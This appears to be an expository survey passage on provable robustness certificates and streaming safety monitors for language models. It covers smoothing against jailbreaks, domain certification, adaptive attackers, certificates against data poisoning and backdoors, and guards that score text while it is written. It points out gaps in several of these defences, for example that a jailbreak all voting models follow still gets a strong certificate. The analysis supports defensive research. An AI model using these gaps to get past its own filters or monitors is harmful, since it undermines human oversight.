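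However, the certificate has an error. According to the theorem, the decision holds if the winner's lead over the runner-up is more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by one. A lead can't exceed 1, so by the proof ρ must be above one half, as in the simple masking argument. The table below compares the most replacements the proof could certify with the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

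| Share of tokens visible | Most replacements the proof allows | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

The proof certifies nothing at the recommended setting of 70%. The attacks' low success rate may still be real, but it is a measurement, so the judges could be wrong and untried attacks could succeed more often.

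A safety filter can get around the need for a majority. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, flag an input as unsafe if the share of noisy copies that look unsafe is above a threshold τ well below one half. For an image, the radius becomes

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, R is 1.28, twice the radius of a majority vote. A lower threshold helps with masking too. With 70% of the words visible and τ = 0.1, a filter that flags more than 80% of the copies provably still flags the text after one word is replaced. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms, because the filter flags any harmless input that looks unsafe in more than a tenth of its copies.

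Delattre and colleagues' main result covers attacks that change an image and its accompanying text at the same time. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee joint robustness, because an attack can stay within both limits and still change the verdict on the combination. Their certificate protects the filter's decision to flag an input. It doesn't cover harmful inputs that the filter already misses or the text that a model writes in reply.

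### A bound for every prompt

A limit on edits is a poor description of an attacker who can write anything. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, put no limit on the prompt and bound the output instead. They have in mind systems with a narrow purpose, such as a health service's chatbot that should never explain how to commit tax fraud. For a forbidden text y, they look for a small number ε such that

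P(the system writes y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x

Their algorithm, VALID, combines two models. One is a capable general model L. The other is a small guide model G, which has trained only on text from the intended domain and never reads the prompt. The system answers a prompt x as follows:

1. L writes a reply y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system returns y if log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN.
3. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

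With k = 3, a reply passes only if L gives its tokens, on geometric average, at most 2³ = 8 times the probability that G gives them. The threshold includes the factor N because the ratio for a whole reply tends to grow with its length. If L gives every token of a suitable reply twice the probability that G does, the ratio is 2 for one token and 1,024 for ten, so a fixed threshold would reject long replies just for being long.

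The proof is short. If y fails the test, the system never returns it. If y passes, the test itself implies that L writes y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Each attempt therefore returns y with at most that probability, and adding up the T attempts gives

P(the system writes y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right, so no prompt can push the probability above this bound.

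An attack usually tries to make the model more likely to write the target text, but under this test that gets the text rejected. Suppose someone wants a medical chatbot to write "The cow drinks milk" and orders it to repeat the sentence. L gives the sentence a probability close to 1, so the ratio to G is enormous and the system rejects the reply. The sentence can pass the test only if the prompt makes L unlikely to write it.

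Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters, and the general models had about 2 billion or 8 billion. In all three domains, when they set k so that the system rejected 10% of suitable texts, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the out-of-domain texts.

A deployer would more likely fix the bound first and then check how much less useful the system becomes. In the medical domain, a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every out-of-domain test text meant rejecting 15% of suitable answers when L had one attempt. Emde and colleagues also scored the system on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, counting an answer only if L chose correctly and VALID accepted the correct written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more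 attempts reduces the refusals, while the bound grows only in proportion to T.

The proof works because the guide, G, doesn't use the prompt, but this also lets some bad answers through. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to a question about tax returns, but a tax chatbot could give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower, and G would not detect the problem. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. They also expect that a guide this small often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. VALID can keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it may not stop the chatbot from recommending twice the safe dose of a drug.

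### One text or all of them?

The bounds look extremely small partly because each one applies to a single text. Take k = 3 and T = 1, and suppose that G gives every token of a forbidden text a probability of 0.01. The bound is then 8 · 0.01 = 0.08 per token, so for a text of 50 tokens it is

0.08⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵

Harmful instructions can take many forms, however. If an author could choose among 20 such tokens at each position and the result were always forbidden, there would be 20⁵⁰ forbidden texts. Their bounds add up to

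20⁵⁰ · 0.08⁵⁰ = 1.6⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6 · 10¹⁰

A probability is never above 1, so this sum provides no information. The system may write such texts very rarely, but the certificate doesn't establish this.

The bound for all forbidden texts of length N together is 2^(kN) · T times the total probability that G gives them. With one attempt, k = 3 and N = 50, the bound is useful only if that total is below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Nobody can compute the total, because there are too many texts and no exact description of which ones are forbidden. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable, and they report the largest bound for any single text in a finite sample of out-of-domain texts, which may not include the worst one.

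The difference matters when a deployer chooses ε. A system that handles 10 requests per second handles about 315 million a year. Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a deployer who can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That is low enough for one particular text, because the system would write it at most 0.3 times a year on average. For a list of 1,000 forbidden texts, the same ε allows up to 315 forbidden responses a year on average.

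*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the total probability of harmful replies to a single given prompt, whatever their wording. The simplest method is to sample replies. If an error-free judge finds nothing harmful in 10,000 of them, the probability is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Those samples give a lower bound of zero, so the paper's method steers the model toward harmful replies to find a higher lower bound that is still rigorous. An attacker can choose a prompt that nobody sampled, and any harmful wording will do, so limiting the chance of a successful attack would take a bound that covers all prompts and all harmful texts at once.

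## Can a certificate cover a sequence of dependent steps?

A certificate for an image assumes that the attacker acts once, before the model gives its answer. An agent that reads a web page, acts, and then reads the next page gives an attacker a new chance at every step. The attacker can also choose each move after seeing how the agent responded to the last one.

A proof about one step can fail to apply even if nobody interferes between steps, because each step depends on the words before it. Suppose a model writes "Take one tablet daily", and a proof shows that an attacker can't change the word "one" when it follows "Take". If the attacker can change the first word to "Crush", the proof no longer applies.

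### An attacker who reacts

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers who react to what they see. Their agents play simple games, receiving an observation at each step, such as a video frame, and choosing an action. The attacker may shift the observation at step t by εₜ, and it knows everything that has happened so far. It has one budget B for the whole game:

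√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where ‖εₜ‖ is the straight-line size of the shift. The defense, called policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent acts on it.

The proof of randomized smoothing for images requires the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image to form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. In a game, this condition can fail from the second step on. Suppose each observation is a single number, and the agent's first action reveals whether the first noise value was positive. The attacker raises the second observation by 0.3 if that noise value was positive and lowers it by 0.3 if it was negative. If we plot each pair of noisy observations as a point on a plane, the attack moves the right half of the cloud up and the left half down. The result is not a shifted copy of the original cloud, so the proof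 for images doesn't cover it.

The proof for images rests on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. Among all systems that succeed with probability p without an attack, it identifies the one that an attack would hurt most. Kumar and colleagues prove an adaptive version by working backward from the end of the game. Once everything before the last two shifts is fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian, for which the worst case depends only on the size of a shift and not on its direction. Replacing the two shifts with a single earlier one of the same combined size therefore leaves the worst case unchanged. Repeating this step leads to an attacker who spends the whole budget on the first observation and never reacts to anything. The result is

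P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the formula for image classifiers, with the total budget B in place of the size of a single change. For p = 0.9 and B/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ(1.28 − 0.5) is 0.78. An agent that wins 90% of its noisy games therefore wins at least 78% under any attack within the budget, whether or not the attacker reacts. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues construct a game that attains it.

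*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a defense that adapts to each image. The classifier uses a noisy copy of the image to decide which parts matter, then uses a second noisy copy of those parts. The paper relies on differential privacy, which limits how much a noisy output can reveal about its input. Two noisy copies with σ = 1 each give the same certificate as one with σ = 0.71, even if the second depends on the first.

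### One guarantee for the whole game

In policy smoothing, success can be any yes-or-no outcome of the whole game. Earlier methods tried to prove that an attack changes no action at any step, and a single step without a certificate could make the guarantee for the total score worthless. In the video game Pong, it often doesn't matter how the agent moves while the ball is flying away. If the agent moves up half the time and down half the time, neither action has a majority to certify. Such steps don't affect a certificate for the outcome. This certificate also covers attackers who save their budget for the moments when the ball is close to the paddle, while one that assumes a fixed allowance per step would not.

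Kumar and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 noisy games. In a single round of Pong, which typically takes about 100 steps, the guaranteed performance was better than an undefended agent's performance under an actual attack. The same was true for balancing a pole on a cart.

The certificate became useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The theorem must cover games in which one disturbance affects everything that follows, but each round of Pong starts almost afresh. An attacker who perturbs 25 rounds equally needs √25, or five, times the budget for one round. A fivefold increase in B/σ, from 0.5 to 2.5, lowers the guarantee in the example from 78% to 11%.

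In *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) avoid this problem for models that read only a fixed number of recent inputs. An altered input can affect only a few of these models' outputs, and the guarantee for average performance doesn't depend on the length of the stream. The method doesn't help with a language model that reads the whole text so far.

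### Why the proof doesn't carry over to tokens

The proof of policy smoothing depends on noise that is the same in every direction. Randomly masking or deleting tokens lacks this symmetry, so smoothing a conversation that way would need a different proof. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues' approach could in principle handle other kinds of noise, but someone would have to calculate how the noise's effects combine over several steps.

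Adding Gaussian noise to the tokens' embeddings would restore the symmetry. However, as in adversarial training, most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text, and someone who controls a web page can rewrite the whole page. The budget B would then have little connection to the attacker's actual abilities. A judge would also be needed to decide whether an attack succeeded, because the outcome of a conversation is rarely as clear as the score in Pong.

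*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) covers a setting closer to token generation. It certifies an agent's average score when an attacker may replace a limited number of the agent's actions. To simplify the analysis, it assumes the attacker makes all the replacements at the start. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case, but only for Gaussian noise.

The evidence about adaptive attacks on language-model agents comes from measurements. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that tests with fixed attacks overestimated the robustness of four kinds of defense. The paper's own defense held the success rate of six families of adaptive attack below 10%, but a different attack might succeed more often.

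### A vote among separately trained models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses the problem of the changing prefix, but for a different threat. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data and leaves the prompt alone.

They start from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a method for classifiers. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of several separate parts of the data, called shards. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models vote. Because an example's shard depends on that example alone, adding or removing one example affects only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single bad example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote.

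If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the result withstands k changes to the training data whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

because each change can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. A vote of 14 to 6 therefore withstands three poisoned examples, which could at worst make it 11 to 9. A fourth could produce a tie. These figures are for examples that the attacker adds or removes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since the new version may belong to a different shard, so the same vote withstands only one alteration.

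This certificate has no failure probability if the same data always produce the same model and votes. Levine and Feizi ensure this for training by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed. If language models sample tokens, the random numbers used for sampling must be fixed too.

### From one token to a prefix

To write a text, all the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the prefix, and vote on the next token from there. If the first token withstands k changes, the poisoned and unpoisoned systems both go on to the second token with the same prefix. The second vote is then a fair basis for a certificate, and if that token also withstands k changes, the same reasoning applies to the third. The number of changes that the first L tokens withstand together is therefore at least

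min(k₁, k₂, …, k_L)

where kᵢ is the number that token i withstands on its own. Suppose that five tokens withstand 4, 3, 5, 1 and 6 changes. Against three changes, the certificate covers the first three tokens. The wide margin at the fifth is no help, because the models voted on it with the original fourth token in place, and the attacker may have changed that one.

This voting-based guarantee can be as strong for a long text as for a single token if every vote is decisive, but it fails if even one vote is close. The guarantee from token-by-token conformal prediction, by contrast, automatically weakens as the text gets longer.

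### Any change, or a harmful one?

Ghitu and Wicker call a text stable if poisoning within the budget can't change any of its tokens. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since safety doesn't depend on whether advice about cleaning begins with "You" or "To". They therefore also define validity, which means poisoning can't make the system write a particular harmful text.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, had already worked out when an attacker can force a particular action on a game-playing agent trained in shards. The same condition applies to tokens. Let nₐ be the number of votes for token a, and let h be the harmful token. After K changes, h has at most n_h + K votes, and the attacker has to bring every other token down to that level. Apart from ties, this is possible only if

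Σ max(nₐ − n_h − K, 0) ≤ K, summed over all tokens a other than h

Suppose that ten models vote for "You", eight for "To", two for "Please" and none for "Mix". Changing one vote can produce a tie between "You" and "To", so the token isn't stable against even one change. Forcing "Mix" takes six changes, because five would give "Mix" only five votes, and bringing "You" and "To" down to five each would mean moving eight.

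Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, does a similar calculation for language models, but the printed formula has a flaw. When a safe token leads a harmful one by 14 votes to 6, the formula gives 10 as the number of changes needed, although four produce a tie and five make the harmful token win. The formula gives the harmful token's final vote count instead of the number of votes it has to gain, which is the same if the token starts with none. If the experiments used the printed formula, some of their validity results are too high.

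They tested three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, splitting a dataset of preferred and rejected replies into 20 shards. For validity, the harmful text was the less safe reply in each pair. They assumed that the system had already written part of it and asked whether poisoning could force the next token. The horizon is the average number of tokens before the certificate fails:

| Horizon in tokens, range over three models | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
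|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, simple vote | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability, with a run-off | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Validity | 20.5–25.4 | 18.5–21.8 | 8.2–9.2 |

A run-off adds a second round between the two leading tokens. Even then, one poisoned example limits the stable part of an answer to about eight tokens, which is shorter than most sentences. Ten changes would defeat any certificate from 20 shards, because they can turn a unanimous vote into a tie.

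The validity horizons are longer, but each one applies to a single harmful text. An attacker who can't force that wording may still force another with the same meaning. The test is cautious for that exact wording, because one token the attacker can't force is enough to block the whole sentence.

The models can also vote on phrases of several tokens. With five-token phrases, checking validity took about a fifth of the computation and gave similar guarantees. But longer phrases split the votes among more candidates, which is also why voting on whole texts fails. Even so, Ghitu and Wicker found stronger certificates for some later phrases, because the models tended to produce the same stock refusals.

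When a step isn't secure, Wu and colleagues list every action that poisoning could cause there, follow each resulting game to its end, and report the lowest total score. This gives a guarantee for the outcome, as policy smoothing does, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps make about a million games to follow. The method also assumes that an action always has the same effect.

Voting can help against attacks that are too large for any certificate to cover. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's tests, an attacker poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make a model mention a chosen company or topic. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the 20 voting models. That much poisoned data probably reached every shard, so the proof gives no guarantee here.

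### Choosing a tool with 500 models

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker studied agents that call external tools, for example to send a payment. They divided 50,000 examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. The system chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

In the median case, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid call. Altering about half as many examples would also be enough. The highest possible figure for 500 shards is 250, so nearly all the models must have agreed. But models can agree on a mistake. The system picked the wrong tool in a third of cases, where a strong certificate only means that the wrong choice is hard to change. The task is also closer to classification than to writing free text,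 because the tools come from a known list of 150.

Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest. This method was up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes fell to 163.

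More shards make a stronger certificate possible but leave each model with less data, in this case 100 examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones, which would make this trade-off hard to avoid. Voting among models trained on separate shards comes within a constant factor of that limit if each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

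### Does an attack have to last?

Ghitu and Wicker also offer a certificate for conversations with several turns. They count an attack as successful only if the system repeats its dangerous advice when the user asks, "Are you sure?" This makes the attacker's task harder and the certificate stronger. The definition is reasonable for a user who always double-checks, but not for an agent whose first action can cause harm, such as sending money to the wrong account.

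*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates an upper limit on how many predictions an attacker can change at the same time. The attacker must choose one set of examples to poison, and the best set for one prompt may not be the best for another. The result limits the number of changed answers but doesn't determine which ones change. If at most five answers out of 100 can change together, an attacker who cares about only one answer may still be able to change it.

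The experiments used batches of 100 separate prompts, with a fixed set of votes for each. In a conversation, the second prompt includes the first answer. If poisoning changes that answer, the votes computed for the second turn no longer apply, which is the changing-prefix problem again.

The collective calculation extended the simple vote's stability horizon by about one token at one change and by almost nothing at nine. It extended the validity horizon at nine changes from 8 or 9 tokens to between 21 and 23. On Gemma2-2B, the share of prompts whose first token was safe from nine changes rose from 26% to 95.5%.

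These validity results are too good to be consistent with the attacker the proof assumes. On Gemma, seven changes were enough to force the harmful first token for 34% of the prompts, with each prompt considered separately. If the harmful token starts with no votes, seven changes can overcome a safe token with at most 14. If an attacker instead poisons nine of the 20 shards, picked at random, and uses the same nine for every prompt, the harmful token has at least nine votes each time. A safe token that had 14 votes keeps an average of 7.7 among the other 11 models, and it ends up with fewer than nine in 78% of random picks. So about a quarter of all prompts should fail together, whereas the published certificate allows only 4.5%. A careful choice of shards could only increase the number of failures.

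The discrepancy may come from the optimization problem as printed, which lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, while the accompanying proof excludes exactly those models. Whatever the cause, the long multi-turn horizons for validity shouldn't count as proved.

### Poisoned data and hostile prompts

A shard-based certificate compares two systems that receive the same prompt, one trained on clean data and one on poisoned data. It proves that they give the same answer, or that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful answer. It covers only the data divided into shards. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, all the models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every model's vote.

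Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting among models trained on different shards protects against these too, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. The models have to vote on the prompt that includes the trigger, since a certificate for the prompt without it wouldn't apply.

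A jailbreak works without any poisoned data. If a hostile prompt causes all 20 models to begin a harmful answer with the same token, the vote is unanimous and that token gets the strongest possible stability certificate.

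## How can a monitor judge a text while it is being written?

Where no certificate rules out a harmful answer, a system can still watch for one and stop it. Checking only the prompt is too early, because the same prompt can lead to very different answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), seven open models answered about 6,000 prompts, 53% of which their source datasets had labeled "malicious". Only 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful answer from any model, and just 18 got one from all seven. If the system checks only the finished answer, the user may already have read it or an agent may have acted on it.

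A monitor that runs while a text is being written has to judge the incomplete text many times as it grows, whereas a classifier makes a single decision about each input.

### Guards trained on finished answers

A guard is a judge that screens prompts or answers for harm. Most guards were trained on finished answers, but the beginning of an answer is often ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that starts "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure.

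Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five guards on complete answers and then showed them only the beginnings of new ones. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if a guard ranks harmful answers above harmless ones. Random guessing would score about 0.036, because that is the share of answers that were harmful. From the first 30% of the text, the guards reached about 85% to 95% of their score on full answers.

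The beginning of an answer contains much of the information, but a threshold chosen for full answers may not suit it. The best guard, a version of Llama Guard, scored 0.885 on full answers and 0.05 when it saw only the prompt. At the full-answer threshold, it flagged nearly every prompt, so a monitor that made its first check before the answer began would have stopped almost everything. The 30% mark is also hard to use because nobody knows how long an answer will be while the model is still writing it.

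### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 5% of safe texts each time it looks. If a monitor looks 20 times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A monitor's repeated checks of one text are not independent. If it wrongly flags a harmless recipe at token 40, it will probably flag it again at token 41. The chance of at least one false alarm may therefore be much lower than if the checks were independent.

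The union bound would allow only 0.25% per look to keep the total below 5%. This is stricter than necessary if most looks repeat each other, and the developer would have to know the number of looks in advance.

### One threshold for the most alarming score

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a verifier that scores the text after every step, for example by estimating the probability that the text so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a threshold λ, without counting how many times it has checked the text.

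A safe trajectory (the whole sequence of outputs in one task or conversation) causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so its other scores and the dependence between scores don't matter. Each trajectory therefore counts as one data point, as a complete answer does in split conformal prediction. The rule for choosing λ is the same as for chains of thought. For a false alarm rate of at most 5%, λ is the highest threshold at which no more than four of 99 safe calibration trajectories trigger an alarm.

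This guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a stricter rule that limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set to δ, as Quach and colleagues' method does for sampled answers. The stricter rule can produce a usable threshold only if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and n the number of successful calibration trajectories. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 59 successful trajectories, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%. With exactly 59, the monitor has to stay silent on all of them. If its true false alarm rate were above 5%, it would pass that test less than 5% of the time. With 99 trajectories, the stricter rule lets one of them trigger an alarm, compared with four under the rule for averages.

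Only successful trajectories count toward the 59. If a model succeeds at 26% of its tasks, a developer has to label about 227 trajectories to find that many.

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that flagging every trajectory whose estimated chance of success falls below some level doesn't control the false alarm rate, even if the verifier making the estimates is well calibrated. Suppose 30% of the trajectories on a set of hard tasks succeed, and the verifier correctly gives each one a probability of 0.3. A rule that flags everything below 0.4 then flags all the successful trajectories too.

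### Accumulating evidence

A threshold on single scores ignores evidence that builds up slowly. Five slightly doubtful steps in a row may be worse news than one very doubtful step, but they might never cross the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore combine all the scores so far into a likelihood ratio:

Mₜ = p₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / p₁(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here p₀ is the probability of these scores in a trajectory that fails, and p₁ their probability in one that succeeds.

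Suppose a verifier marks each step as good or doubtful, and it marks 40% of steps as doubtful in trajectories that fail and 10% in those that succeed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the steps are independent, although the method doesn't require it. Each doubtful step then multiplies the likelihood ratio of failure to success by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each good step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Two doubtful steps raise the ratio from 1 to 16, a good step lowers it to 10.7, and another doubtful step raises it to 42.7.

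Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, provides a limit at which to raise the alarm. For a trajectory that succeeds,

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α

With α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the monitor in the example raises an alarm at the fourth step.

The inequality holds because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. In a successful trajectory, the next factor averages 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 0.67 = 1, whatever has happened before. Gamblers who start with $1 and quit on reaching $20 can't end up with more than $1 on average. If more than 5% of them reached $20, the average would exceed $1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of checks, so the monitor can check the ratio after every step of a text of any length.

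Statisticians call a running score with this property an e-process. The likelihood ratio is the e-process whose logarithm grows fastest on average on failing trajectories. In the example, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.36 per step on average and reaches 20 in about ten steps.

In practice nobody knows p₀ and p₁. E-valuator estimates the ratio by training a small classifier for each step, which predicts success from the scores so far. If the classifier gives success a probability of g, and a share π of all trajectories succeed, the estimate is

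Mₜ ≈ (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π)

For g = 0.2 and π = 0.6, this gives 4 · 1.5 = 6.

Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false alarm rate when the ratio is estimated. The main version of E-valuator therefore replaces the limit of 1/α with a calibrated one, based on the highest ratio that each successful calibration trajectory reaches. This applies the stricter threshold rule to a score that also depends on earlier steps. The method needs one set of labeled trajectories to train the classifiers and another to set the threshold.

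### Which method catches more?

The two teams tested both methods and got different results. Sadhuka and colleagues used six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions, and measured power, the share of failing trajectories that a monitor catches. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%. The accumulated ratio caught 78% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 31%. A calibrated threshold on the verifier's own scores caught 36% with a false alarm rate of 12%, far below the limit, which can happen when many trajectories share the same lowest score. The ratio also stopped failing trajectories sooner. On the competition problems of MATH, with a 30% limit, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

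Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors. Two used a single threshold, each set by one of the two rules; for the stricter rule, they used a different statistical bound. The other two were E-valuator with the calibrated limit and E-valuator with the 1/α limit, which they call the anytime version. They also used MATH, with solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems, and by the older Mistral-7B, which solves 26%. To test for harm, they used a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies from a model, and FineHarm, which contains single answers.

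In these tests the simple thresholds raised alarms earlier. On MATH they flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps, while the E-valuator monitors caught more of them but much later. Part of the difference in delay may arise because Schirmer and colleagues averaged it over only the trajectories that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches some difficult cases late therefore gets a longer average, even if it is just as fast on the rest.

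All the monitors stayed within their false alarm limits, except that the anytime version exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Sadhuka and colleagues saw similar violations when they tested a variant of Ville's limit and attributed them to errors in the estimated ratio.

The quality of the verifier seems to matter more than the choice of method. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained to detect harm token by token, power was close to 1, and the simple thresholds did best. On the provoked conversations, where the verifier was Llama Guard, no monitor reached a power of 0.8, and E-valuator with the calibrated limit did best. Accumulating evidence may help most when each score alone provides little information.

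Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probabilities that Mistral gave to its own tokens, which requires almost no extra computation. They scored each step by its least probable token. With a false alarm limit of around 30%, this method caught about half of the wrong solutions, while the external verifier caught more than 90%. Low token probabilities were also a poor sign of unfamiliar input.

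### Guards that score every token

A streaming guard returns a new score after each token. To train one, a developer needs to decide what score an unfinished text should get.

The Qwen team (2025) labels the point at which a text becomes unsafe. For every prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models write continuations. A prefix counts as unsafe if at least 85% of the completed texts are unsafe or controversial and a large language model judges that the prefix itself is already unsafe. The second condition is needed because some models tend to continue even innocent openings harmfully. All tokens from the first unsafe one onward get the label of the full answer. In use, the guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, raises an alarm only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms but doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate.

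In nearly 86% of 813 test answers, the monitor raised its first alarm within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Judging partial text lowered its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful answers caught, by about two points.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train their guard, StreamGuard, to forecast how the text will end. Its target for a prefix is the average harmfulness of M sampled continuations:

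v = (1/M) · Σ h(prefix + continuation)

where h is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed text. They sample 16 continuations from four models. If 12 of them turn out clearly harmful and four clearly harmless, the target is 0.75. An answer that has only announced forbidden instructions can already get a high score this way, while an opening such as "The" gets a low one even if the answer it came from was harmful.

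A forecast depends on which model continues the text. The trained guard stopped 93.8% of unsafe answers by the end of the first unsafe sentence when only Llama 3 8B wrote the continuations, but 85.9% when only Qwen2.5 7B wrote them. If the model in use is better at recovering from a bad beginning than the models used in training, the forecast will overestimate the risk.

With all four models, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the answers in time and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. However, this test is weak evidence about timing, because it contains only unsafe answers and the unsafe sentence comes first in 91% of them. A guard that flagged everything at once would get a perfect score. In a separate test on harmless answers with suspicious vocabulary, StreamGuard flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, which gives some reassurance that neither guard simply flags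 everything.

### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

A guard can do well on such tests without reading the answer. Lenin and colleagues found that 97.8% of the unsafe answers in their first training set were harmful from the first token. A guard trained on them can keep its training loss low by judging the prompt, without learning to find the point where a text becomes harmful.

To test whether their guard did this, they wrote 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the safe answer in none. On the harmful answers, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. Even so, its average F1 on six standard benchmarks was 72.8.

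Their repair is similar to training a model on flawed prefixes. They added 106,043 answers in matched safe and unsafe versions, and about half of the unsafe ones began with harmless text. Training on these alone made the benchmark results worse, so they averaged the weights of the old and the new guard. The result, HaloGuard 2.0, raised 38% fewer false alarms on the benchmarks, and its average F1 was 83.6:

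| Guard | Parameters | What it learns to predict | Average F1 on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | Is the text unsafe by now? | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | Is the text unsafe by now? | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | How harmful will the finished text be? | 81.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Is the text unsafe by now? | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, for finished texts | 8 billion | Is the finished text unsafe? | 83.6 |

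HaloGuard leads the other streaming guards partly because Lenin and colleagues used the comparison benchmarks to develop it. They based some of the new training answers on the old guard's mistakes on these benchmarks, though they kept the benchmark answers themselves out of the training data. They also chose the alarm thresholds on the same benchmarks. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, F1 was 83.3.

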